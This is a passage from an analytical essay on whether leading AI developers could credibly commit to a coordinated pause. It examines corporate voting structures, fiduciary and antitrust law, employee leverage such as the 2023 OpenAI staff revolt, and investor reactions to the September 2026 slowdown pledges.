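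The calculations for companies A and B assume that a ratifier judges an offer only against having no agreement. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, criticizes this assumption, which most models inherited from Putnam. In many real negotiations a refusal reopens the talks, so a ratifier may turn down a deal that is better than nothing in the hope of a better one. In Humphreys's model, two negotiators take turns making offers, and the ratifier accepts an offer only if it is at least as good as waiting for the next one. Ratifiers then affect the result even when they would prefer every possible deal to none. The older models gave them no influence in that case.

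Patience makes such a ratifier more powerful, which sometimes leaves both negotiators worse off. In one of Humphreys's examples, the negotiators would have received 9 and 10 points, but the offer has to change to satisfy a patient ratifier, and they end up with 8.3 and 9.7.

Company A's staff can raise the pledge from three months to five by holding out, even though they looked irrelevant because they would accept anything up to 12 months. An offer of three months is three points from their ideal of six. If they expect that refusing it will bring an offer of five months, which is only one point away, they will refuse unless the delay would lose them more than two points. If they hold out for six, they get nothing, because the investors will not accept more than five.

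## Who has formal power to approve or block a pledge

At the leading AI companies, formal power to approve or block a pledge lies with boards, founders and, at Anthropic and OpenAI, bodies meant to protect a public mission. Outside investors have few or no effective votes at these companies, whereas the example assumed that Company A's investors could stop a pledge.

American company law puts the board of directors in charge of a business. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them or overrule their promises. Stockholders elect directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers and charter changes, but not on whether to delay a model. The formal ratifiers of a pause pledge are therefore the directors and whoever can replace them.

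In an ordinary start-up, investors often have the power to approve or block a pledge. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe how venture capital firms insist on board seats and preferred shares, and often end up with most of the votes. These firms can then use the board to dismiss managers or withhold a budget. None of the five developers below still works this way.

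### Anthropic

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers got very little control. The company has five classes of stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains in more detail:

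| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public, earlier investors, founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of general votes in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
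| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes for the board seats that the trust does not control, so they can decide who fills them. A majority of the founders must agree on how to cast those votes. If they cannot, the votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and outside investors would regain influence. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained at their company for 90 days.

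The trust chooses most of the board. It started with one director out of five and gained more seats over time. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's outside lawyers called it a purpose trust, which means its trustees serve a stated aim instead of a set of beneficiaries. Lichtenberg lists four trustees as of October, with a fifth seat empty: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

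None of the trustees has a financial interest in Anthropic, so they have less reason than investors to mind a delay, but they may not want a longer pause than Dario Amodei does. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

The trustees also cannot accept or reject a pledge themselves. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They have to act through the directors they choose, replacing them if they disapprove.

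Even the trust's majority on the board was insecure in the autumn, because one of its four seats had been vacant since May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), names the directors as of 7 October, before the listing. The trust had elected three, common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders had elected one. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have approved a pledge that the trust's three directors opposed and the other three backed, or abandoned one in the same way.

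Who can override the trust is harder to establish. An older critique by AI Lab Watch argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. But loops found no such power in the company's charter and inferred that any such power must be in the trust's own agreement, which was still private. Under the charter, nobody can convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent.

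Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. This fits an earlier Reuters story, carried in Business Standard as *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which said employees would get a special class of stock to break ties on some issues. If he is right, the trust could not protect a pause that both the founders and the staff wanted to end, but the staff could side with the trust to keep a pause that only the founders wanted to end. Anthropic's employees would then be formal ratifiers in that rare but important case.

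The effect on the win-set depends on whether a company adds a ratifier or removes one. Suppose company A's only formal ratifiers were investors whose ideal pause was 2.5 months, and A then added a trust whose ideal pause was eight months. The trust would accept any pause up to 16 months, but the investors would still refuse more than five, so A still couldn't promise a pause longer than five months.

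The trust would matter later, if somebody wanted to shorten the pause. Once a five-month pause is in force, it stands unless a change is approved. The investors alone would cut it to 2.5 months, but the trust would refuse anything under five. Such a trust therefore makes a pledge harder to break but doesn't make a longer one possible.

Taking votes away from investors can make a longer pledge possible. If A's founders and its trust were the only formal ratifiers, and the founders' ideal pause were four months, the longest pause that could be ratified would rise from five months to eight. Anthropic's founders now decide most general votes, though investors without an effective vote can still sell their shares.

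### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity, so it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its restructuring in October 2025. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, which runs the business. The foundation alone appoints the group's directors, and it can remove them. After the restructuring, the foundation held about 26 per cent of the equity, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

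Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, published her conditions in a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum with OpenAI. The most important condition for a pause pledge lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee order safeguards, including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but may only observe the group's board.

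The committee can stop a release but cannot order one, so it has no way to veto a pause. Like the trust in the example, it protects restraint that already exists. It is less clear whether the committee could enforce a promise about training or internal use, since the conditions explicitly cover only release. If Altman promised a rival that OpenAI would stop a training run, the group's board would be the body to hold him to it.

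The foundation is a weaker check than its powers suggest, because its directors are unlikely to reverse a launch they approved as directors of the group. In October 2025 every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the group's board. The attorneys general required that a second foundation director be independent of that board within a year.

The attorneys general have no vote on a pledge, but OpenAI must notify them of major changes to its governance, and they can go to court if it breaks its undertakings. These terms may not be permanent, and one sceptic told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement if its structure hurt its share price in a public offering. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June. Altman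 has since ruled out a listing in 2026, so outsiders know less about OpenAI's voting stock than about Anthropic's.

Microsoft's rights in OpenAI are mostly commercial. The terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and left it free to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) alone or with others. The announced terms did not include a veto over how fast OpenAI works. Microsoft's freedom to develop AI without OpenAI should worry a rival negotiating with OpenAI more than a veto would, because a pause at OpenAI would not bind Microsoft, its largest outside stockholder.

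Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that mission-minded outsiders can use the control they hold at companies like these. Investors, cloud partners and founders supply the money, computing power and expertise, so an overseer may give way to them rather than let the company fail. Outsiders also know less than insiders about the product, so they can misjudge a risk even with good motives. At OpenAI, for example, the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 had to take him back within days.

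### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Elon Musk had voting control of SpaceX when it filed to go public in May, with 85.1 per cent of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). investingLive (2026) reported from the filing that he held 12.3 per cent of the Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and 93.6 per cent of the Class B shares, which carry ten.

Under SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the prospectus, Class B shareholders elect a majority of the board and all shareholders together elect the rest, so Musk can choose every director. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. In May, Fortune (2026) described a letter in which a group of investors complained that he could be fired only if he voted against himself.

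When one person controls a company, as Musk controls SpaceX, the chief negotiator is also the only formal ratifier. If Musk's ideal pause were six months and the alternative were no pause, SpaceX could promise any pause up to 12 months. No director or other stockholder could force him to break that promise, or to keep it if he changed his mind in the second month. Concentrated control makes involuntary defection less likely and voluntary defection easier, so a rival has to judge Musk's intentions and can mostly ignore his board.

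The White House Accord calls for an independent board committee. Fan and Nguyen had already proposed that the law should require AI start-ups to have a board committee on safety. At SpaceX, such a committee would be weaker because its members would owe their seats to the person they were supposed to restrain.

Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is similar. He has about 60 per cent of the votes through shares with extra voting power, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Zuckerberg signed the accord himself, and Meta needed no one else's formal consent.

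Google differs because its chief executive does not control it. Its parent company, Alphabet, has three classes of shares, which carry ten votes, one vote and no votes. In recent annual filings, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have together held slightly more than half of the votes, but neither has had a majority alone. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, therefore needs the support of a board that the two founders can together replace. If Page and Brin disagreed about a pause, the outside stockholders would have the deciding votes, much as they would at Anthropic if its founders were deadlocked. Demis Hassabis would have to persuade Pichai first.

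### What directors may lawfully promise

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who want to keep a pledge must still meet their duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders, and courts expect them to pursue the stockholders' long-term interest. A chief executive might therefore tell a rival that the law forbids an expensive pause.

Weiss shows that this excuse is usually weak. Directors may give weight to safety whenever they can plausibly say it serves stockholders in the long run, and judges rarely second-guess them. He adds that such suits are rare in venture-backed start-ups, where a reputation for suing founders hurts investors. That second point applies less to publicly traded companies, whose shareholders have no such reputation to protect.

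Benefit corporation law loosens the duty further. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under the Delaware statute, an informed and disinterested director meets this requirement as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. A suit claiming that a six-month pause had wasted stockholders' money would probably fail.

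The same discretion protects a director who votes to end the pause. Only stockholders, not members of the public, can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they need to hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic said it created its trust partly because benefit corporation status lets directors consider the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. OpenAI's directors have a formally stricter rule. On questions of safety and security, the attorneys general's conditions allow them to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' profits.

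Delaware law also limits how tightly a board can bind itself. The leading case is *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 2003. NCS, a struggling supplier of pharmacy services, had agreed to merge with Genesis Health Ventures. The agreement required a stockholder vote even if the board stopped recommending the merger, and two stockholders with a majority of the votes had promised to vote for it. The contract contained no *fiduciary out*, a clause that lets directors withdraw when their duties require it. Omnicare then offered more than twice as much. NCS's directors withdrew their recommendation of the Genesis merger, but the two stockholders' promised votes were already enough to approve it.

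The court voted three to two against enforcing the arrangement, holding that directors cannot contract away their continuing duty to stockholders. The dissenting judges argued that Genesis would not have made its offer without certainty and that NCS had no other firm offer when it signed.

Delaware's Supreme Court has not overruled *Omnicare*, but lower courts have since read it narrowly. In *Optima v. WCI Steel* (2008) and *OPENLANE* (2011), the state's Court of Chancery declined to block mergers that majority stockholders had approved in writing within about a day of signing, which left hardly any time for a better offer. In 2024 the state legislature let companies sign contracts with their stockholders that restrict what the company may do, although directors' duties still apply.

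The case concerned the sale of a company, and it is uncertain how far it applies to a pause pledge. Boards routinely sign long supply contracts they may later regret, and a court might well enforce an ordinary three-month pause. A board that promised a rival not to train for a year, with no exit if the rival cheated, would look much more like the board of NCS. SpaceX is a separate matter because it moved its legal home to Texas in 2024.

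Cautious lawyers would therefore ask for an exit clause, which makes a pledge easier to ratify but less credible. If A's directors can end a 12-month pause whenever they think their duties require it, B can count on very little of it. B would trust the pledge more if the exit depended on something outsiders can check, such as an embedded evaluator's report that a rival has resumed training, rather than on the directors' own judgment.

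### Antitrust limits on a joint slowdown

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. This ban does not apply to a company that slows down by itself, because it has made no agreement. Two rivals that agree to slow down together are limiting what they supply, and courts are more suspicious of such agreements than of almost any other kind. The matching that raised A's limit from one month to five therefore creates the legal problem.

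Good intentions are a poor defence for restraining competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that nobody may justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Amodei's case for pacing closely resembles the engineers' argument, because he thinks the race makes the product unsafe.

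The Justice Department also sued the big American carmakers in 1969 for allegedly conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution. The case ended in a settlement that barred such agreements. The carmakers' alleged purpose was the opposite of Amodei's, since they were accused of delaying a safety improvement. But the case shows that a pact about the pace of research can be illegal even without price fixing.

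Even a public offer can create antitrust risk. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, told stock analysts on a call how his company would end a price war if its main rival cooperated. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis accepted an order not to repeat it. A conditional pause pledge is similar because a company offers to pause if its rivals do. Regulators may well treat a plan to prevent a catastrophe differently from a plan to raise coupon prices, but a company's lawyers cannot be sure they will.

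Companies can reduce their antitrust risk in several ways. They can lobby together for a law that slows everyone down, because the Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint petitions to government. Joint work on how to measure capability is usually easier to defend than an agreement on how much capability each company will build, so Kaplan's exchange with OpenAI over perplexity carries less risk than the limits Altman and Brockman hoped to attach to it. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable answer would not stop customers or competitors from suing, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages.

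This kind of legal risk affects short pauses as well as long ones. Suppose A's investors expect to lose two points to legal trouble from any joint pause with B, whatever its length. They lose 2.5 points with no pause, so they would accept only pauses within half a month of their ideal. That limits them to two to three months, when they previously accepted anything up to five. B's investors, with an ideal of four months and the same expected legal loss, would accept two to six. The companies could still agree on two or three months. If the expected legal loss rose above 2.5 points, A's investors would refuse every joint pause, and A could promise at most the one month it would accept alone.

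## How staff approve or reject a pledge

Employees of the leading AI companies have almost no formal say over a pledge, apart from whatever votes Anthropic's special class of stock gives them. They approve a pledge to pause by working to the slower schedule. To reject one, they have to make it too damaging for the company to carry out. Their most effective way of overruling a board so far has been to threaten to leave together.

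### Petitions, refusals and leaks

A petition requires little of employees, and companies can often ignore it. Early in 2026 hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter calling for limits on military AI, while both companies were reportedly negotiating for a Pentagon arrangement that Anthropic had turned down. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories accused officials of playing the companies off against each other and wanted colleagues at rival firms to know where they stood. Fortune reported that OpenAI struck its deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after a company-wide meeting. The petition did not delay the deal, but Altman said the contract kept limits on surveillance and weapons, so the staff may have got some of what they wanted.

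Refusing a particular task is riskier for the employee and can achieve more. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had also refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive military work, and that the company postponed the feature.

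Refusing to work mostly helps employees who want to keep a pause. If a company ordered a training run during a promised pause, its engineers could decline to start it. Employees who oppose the pause can't block it this way, because the company has asked them to stop work. They can do the replacement work badly or leave.

Leaks also help people who want a pledge kept, since an employee who sees secret training can tell a reporter. Companies have tried to prevent such leaks. The Hill reported that in 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees who would not promise to avoid criticizing the company had risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after Vox published them in May 2024.

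### What makes a threat to leave strong or weak

Employees count as ratifiers only if the company could not quickly replace them. Few people have trained a frontier model, and rivals want to hire them, so a research team that threatens to leave can seriously harm the company.

The option of joining a rival gives more leverage to researchers who oppose a unilateral pause than to those who want one. An opponent can threaten to move to a company that is still training, while a supporter has nowhere better to go if every rival is racing. The threat is much weaker against a joint pause, because the rival has stopped too.

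Shares weaken employees' threat to resign. Employees usually earn their shares over several years and lose the unearned part if they leave, so many will put up with a decision they dislike. Shares also give them some of the investors' interests, since a long pause could lower the share price. Once employees can sell, however, their shares make it easier to quit. Anthropic's listing in November should eventually have this effect on its longest-serving staff. OpenAI has put off its listing, so its employees still depend on share sales that the company arranges, which gives management some influence over when they can afford to leave.

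AI is also doing more of the work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, AI agents were working six interactive hours for every hour employees worked. The company was also giving a smaller share of its technical jobs to junior people. These changes make some staff easier to replace, but Wilmers and colleagues also found that human attention had become the bottleneck, because somebody has to direct the agents and read what they produce. A small senior group may therefore have gained power, even if other employees lost it.

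Employees' own forecasts suggest that this power will shrink. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030. The survey covered 1,334 employees (Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). If the staff are right, threatening to leave will give them leverage for only a few more years. They also have a selfish reason to favour a pause, since it would delay their own replacement.

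These findings cover what staff expect rather than what they want. No survey with a known sample and response rate seems to have covered whether AI company employees would accept a slowdown, or for how long, so the evidence has to come from what employees have signed and done.

### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Brockman resigned in protest, and Microsoft soon offered both men a new research unit to run.

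On Monday the staff sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman. About 500 people had signed at the outset and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747 out of 770, or 97 per cent, by the end of the day. Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, signed. So did Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped remove Altman three days earlier and now said he regretted it.

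The staff's threat to leave was credible because they had other job options. They wrote that Microsoft had offered every OpenAI employee a job in the new unit, according to City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) describes Salesforce's efforts to recruit them too.

The directors held out at first, but late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat. The old board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but it gave in to people who had no vote in the decision.

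The staff had support from OpenAI's investors, who were also working for Altman's return, and Microsoft had signalled that it would not object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Fortune (2023) reported that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the staff's letter. But the investors had no power to replace the directors, and had been complaining for days without result. The staff's threat to quit, which could have left the company with 23 employees, was much harder for the board to ignore.

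### Loyalty, money or mission

People have explained the revolt in three ways, each of which implies a different forecast of whether staff would quit in response to a pause.

Loyalty to Altman may have motivated the staff, since they asked for him back and were ready to follow him to another company. If it was their main motive, a chief executive with his standing could probably get staff to accept a long pause just by asking. But senior staff's loyalty did not last. Sutskever left in May 2024, and Murati and the chief research officer, Bob McGrew, left that September. Altman called that September changeover amicable and uncoordinated, according to Fortune (2024).

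Employees had money at stake. Fortune reported that they were selling shares in an offer involving Thrive Capital, an investment firm, that was due to close at the start of December. The sale would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and was unlikely to go ahead at that price if the company fell apart. Threatening to leave was therefore the best way to protect the shares, provided that the board gave in. The weakness of this explanation is that nearly everyone signed, presumably including recent hires with little to sell.

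The staff themselves wrote about the mission, calling the directors unfit to oversee OpenAI and complaining that the board had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Some of them surely meant it. But Microsoft was an odd choice for people who cared most about a charity's purpose, unless they thought the researchers would continue the mission wherever they worked.

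Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later gave a less flattering account. She said staff had heard that the company would collapse unless Altman came back, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him. Toner had an obvious interest in the question, but her first point fits Putnam's theory well. Employees who believe the only alternative to Altman's return is the end of the company will choose his return even if they have doubts about him.

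In November 2023 all these motives favoured the same action, so we cannot tell from the revolt which was strongest. They could conflict over a pause pledge, which would cost shareholders money but might serve the mission. Loyal employees would follow the chief executive either way. The revolt is good evidence that OpenAI's staff can veto a board decision, but we can infer very little from it about how they would use that veto on a pause.

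### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The best evidence on how staff approve or reject a pledge is the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. The letter asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would allow people to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

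akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list on the first day. It held 1,134 signatures, of which 267 were anonymous. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later recorded 1,324.

| Employer | Signatures, 28 July | Senior signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Dario Amodei, chief executive; co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann |
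| OpenAI | 330 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google | 191 | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, vice-president for AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | 62 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, vice-president for AI research |
| All others | 18 | John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines |

Anthropic employees made up almost half of the signatories. Google and Meta each employ tens of thousands of people, so the number who signed at each is little evidence of what most of their staff think. The 18 signatures from everywhere else included those from Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon, and any from Musk's xAI, which would need to take part in a joint pause.

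CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* presented the letter as a demand from workers. But according to Axios, Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. OpenAI also put out a supportive statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world might at some point need to pace AI development.

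A company rarely helps write a petition against itself. The signatories also addressed Washington instead of their employers and made no threat, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 had told the board what they wanted and what they would do if refused. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the letter looks more like leaders building consent than staff applying pressure. An employee who signed below Amodei took little risk, and Amodei learned how many colleagues would endorse the general idea, a number he could also show investors. Schmidt used pressure in similar ways in 1978.

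The support was probably still genuine. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, which people signing only to please their managers had no need to do, though some may dislike publicity. A few wanted more than the letter requested. Schulman, for example, wrote that he would like AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Pressure from staff may have mattered more at Google and Meta, whose chief executives were not among the prominent signatories.

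Company A's staff could sign a statement like this whether their ideal pause was a week or a year. The signatories did state that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone, which is some evidence that they would accept a joint pause but almost no evidence that they would accept a unilateral one.

### The week of 7 September 2026

Six weeks later one of the signatories, Jacob Coxon, resigned. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

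Researchers had left with public warnings before. CNN (2026) reported that in February the former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team wrote as he left that the world was in peril, and an OpenAI researcher warned that the technology could manipulate users. Press accounts in September again described a wave of resignations, but Coxon's was the one that drew attention.

Coxon did not offer to stay if Anthropic slowed down, so the company could not win him back that way. His resignation could have an effect only through publicity and example. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions" (Mathrubhumi, 2026). He also thought agreements between American companies on pacing had become more viable since the attack on Hugging Face.

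Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt trapped, believing that less careful developers would take their place if they slowed down (Euronews, 2026). This may explain why more of them did not follow him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He stayed, and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

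Hubinger may have more influence by staying. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its best critics. OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in 2024. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team there with Sutskever, left in May, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune (2024) listed Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov among those who followed. All three signed the July 2026 letter as employees of Anthropic. Their departures did not stop OpenAI, and probably shifted its staff towards wanting a somewhat shorter pause and Anthropic's staff towards wanting a longer one.

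In the same week that Coxon resigned, Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other AI companies, but warned that rivals might refuse. Siddiqui (2026) reports this in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, drawing on a Bloomberg report of 11 September. Altman had already told reporters in July that pacing was in everyone's interest, as Axios reported. Because his remarks to staff reached Bloomberg within days, rivals also learned that OpenAI was open to coordinating.

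The timing suggests that Coxon did not force the meeting but may have brought the conversation forward by a few days. Pachocki had published an essay on the Sunday, before Coxon resigned, arguing that no company could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. OpenAI had already paused some training, and Altman had been discussing pacing with the White House since at least July.

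### When staff widen or narrow the win-set

Company A's staff would accept a joint pause of up to 12 months, but its investors would accept no more than five, so the staff's approval alone cannot lengthen the pause. To widen the win-set, the staff have to change what the investors expect to happen without a pledge.

Suppose A's researchers credibly threaten to leave if there is no pause, and their departure would leave the investors one point worse off. The threat then works like a one-point side payment and raises A's limit from five months to six. A stronger threat would raise A's limit further only if the departures also hurt the cloud partner. For a pause that B does not match, the same threat would raise the investors' limit from one month to two.

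The threat to resign has to be conditional, unlike Coxon's resignation, and enough people have to join it. It would also be more believable if a cautious employer were hiring. Anthropic may have moved toward being such an employer on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

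Staff lower the upper limit of the win-set once they want a shorter pause than the investors do. If a coming share sale cut their ideal pause from six months to 1.5, they would refuse anything over three months, and A's limit would fall from five months to three. Such resistance is most likely when the pause is unilateral, since rivals would still be hiring. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had both a coming share sale and another employer ready to hire them. A chief executive who expected staff to resist could complete the share sale before announcing the pause.

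## How investors, suppliers and customers constrain a pledge

Investors, suppliers and customers mostly have no vote on a pledge, but each group can make it too expensive to keep. Investors can refuse to fund the company or offer less for its shares. Bills from chip and cloud companies fall due whether or not the developer trains a model. Customers can switch to a rival if the next model is late.

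These pressures make each other worse. A developer that loses customers has less revenue to pay for computing power, so it needs more money from investors just when they are least willing to provide it. If the developer runs short of money, the chief executive may have to end a pause early even though the board and staff still support the pause.

### What investors can do without votes

A developer that spends more than it earns has to keep selling new shares. If it promises a pause, investors will expect profits to come later and offer a lower price per share at the next funding round. The company then has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount.

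This penalty is mild at current valuations. In late September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, Basu reported. If that valuation excludes the new money, the investors would receive about 2.1 per cent of the company. If a pause pledge cut the valuation to $1 trillion, they would receive 2.9 per cent. Existing shareholders' holdings would lose 29 per cent of their value on paper, but raising the same $30 billion would require giving up less than one extra percentage point of the company.

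A refusal to invest at any price is much more serious, but it only works against a company that needs the money soon. Anthropic doesn't, as it had $131 billion on hand in October, before it listed its shares, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI's investors are therefore closer to being ratifiers than Anthropic's, at least until OpenAI completes its funding round.

Investors can also affect a pledge through the staff, who own shares and lose money when the price falls. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that Anthropic's employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, which left the value of the rest dependent on later prices.

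### The market reaction to the September pledges

On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's call for pacing, AI-related shares fell in Asia, Europe and the United States. Sunil (2026), in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*, listed these falls, with the European figures taken from early trading:

| Company | Business | Fall (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Major investor in OpenAI | 10 |
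| Nokia | Network equipment | About 8 |
| Infineon | Chips | More than 7 |
| Micron | Memory chips | About 7 |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | More than 6 |
| Intel | Chips | 6 |
| ASML | Chipmaking machines | More than 5 |
| Samsung Electronics | Memory chips and devices | More than 4 |
| Nvidia | AI chips | More than 3 |

Shares in Amazon and other large cloud companies fell only slightly. Investors seem to have worried mainly about future orders for chips and equipment. Most of the companies whose shares fell have no say in whether Anthropic or OpenAI pauses, and neither developer had listed its shares yet. The falls are therefore better evidence of what suppliers' shareholders feared than of what the developers' own investors would accept.

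Weekend trading on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency platform that offered contracts linked to the two companies, comes closer to measuring that. According to 张's Chinese-language report, *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO！社区热议*, the OpenAI contract fell 7 per cent and the Anthropic contract 2.8 per cent. These markets are small, so a few traders can move the price.

Altman had just ruled out a listing for 2026, which probably explains part of the OpenAI fall and part of SoftBank's. On the Monday, Trump also rejected calls for regulation and attacked Amodei by name, and Coxon had resigned and issued a warning less than a week earlier. One day's prices are not enough to separate the effects of these events, but the listing news affected the Anthropic contract least.

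Traders seem to have expected little of a slowdown. If investors discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, delaying all profits by one month lowers a company's value by about 0.8 per cent. A fall of 2.8 per cent therefore corresponds to a delay of three and a half months. Delaying Anthropic's profits by the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain would have justified a fall of 9 to 17 per cent. Traders either doubted that the slowdown would happen or thought that Anthropic could keep earning money from its existing models.

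It is hard to tell how long the September losses lasted. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that US share indexes were at seven-month lows on 19 November. Any recovery in those indexes after 14 September had therefore been lost by then, but two months of other news also contributed to the decline.

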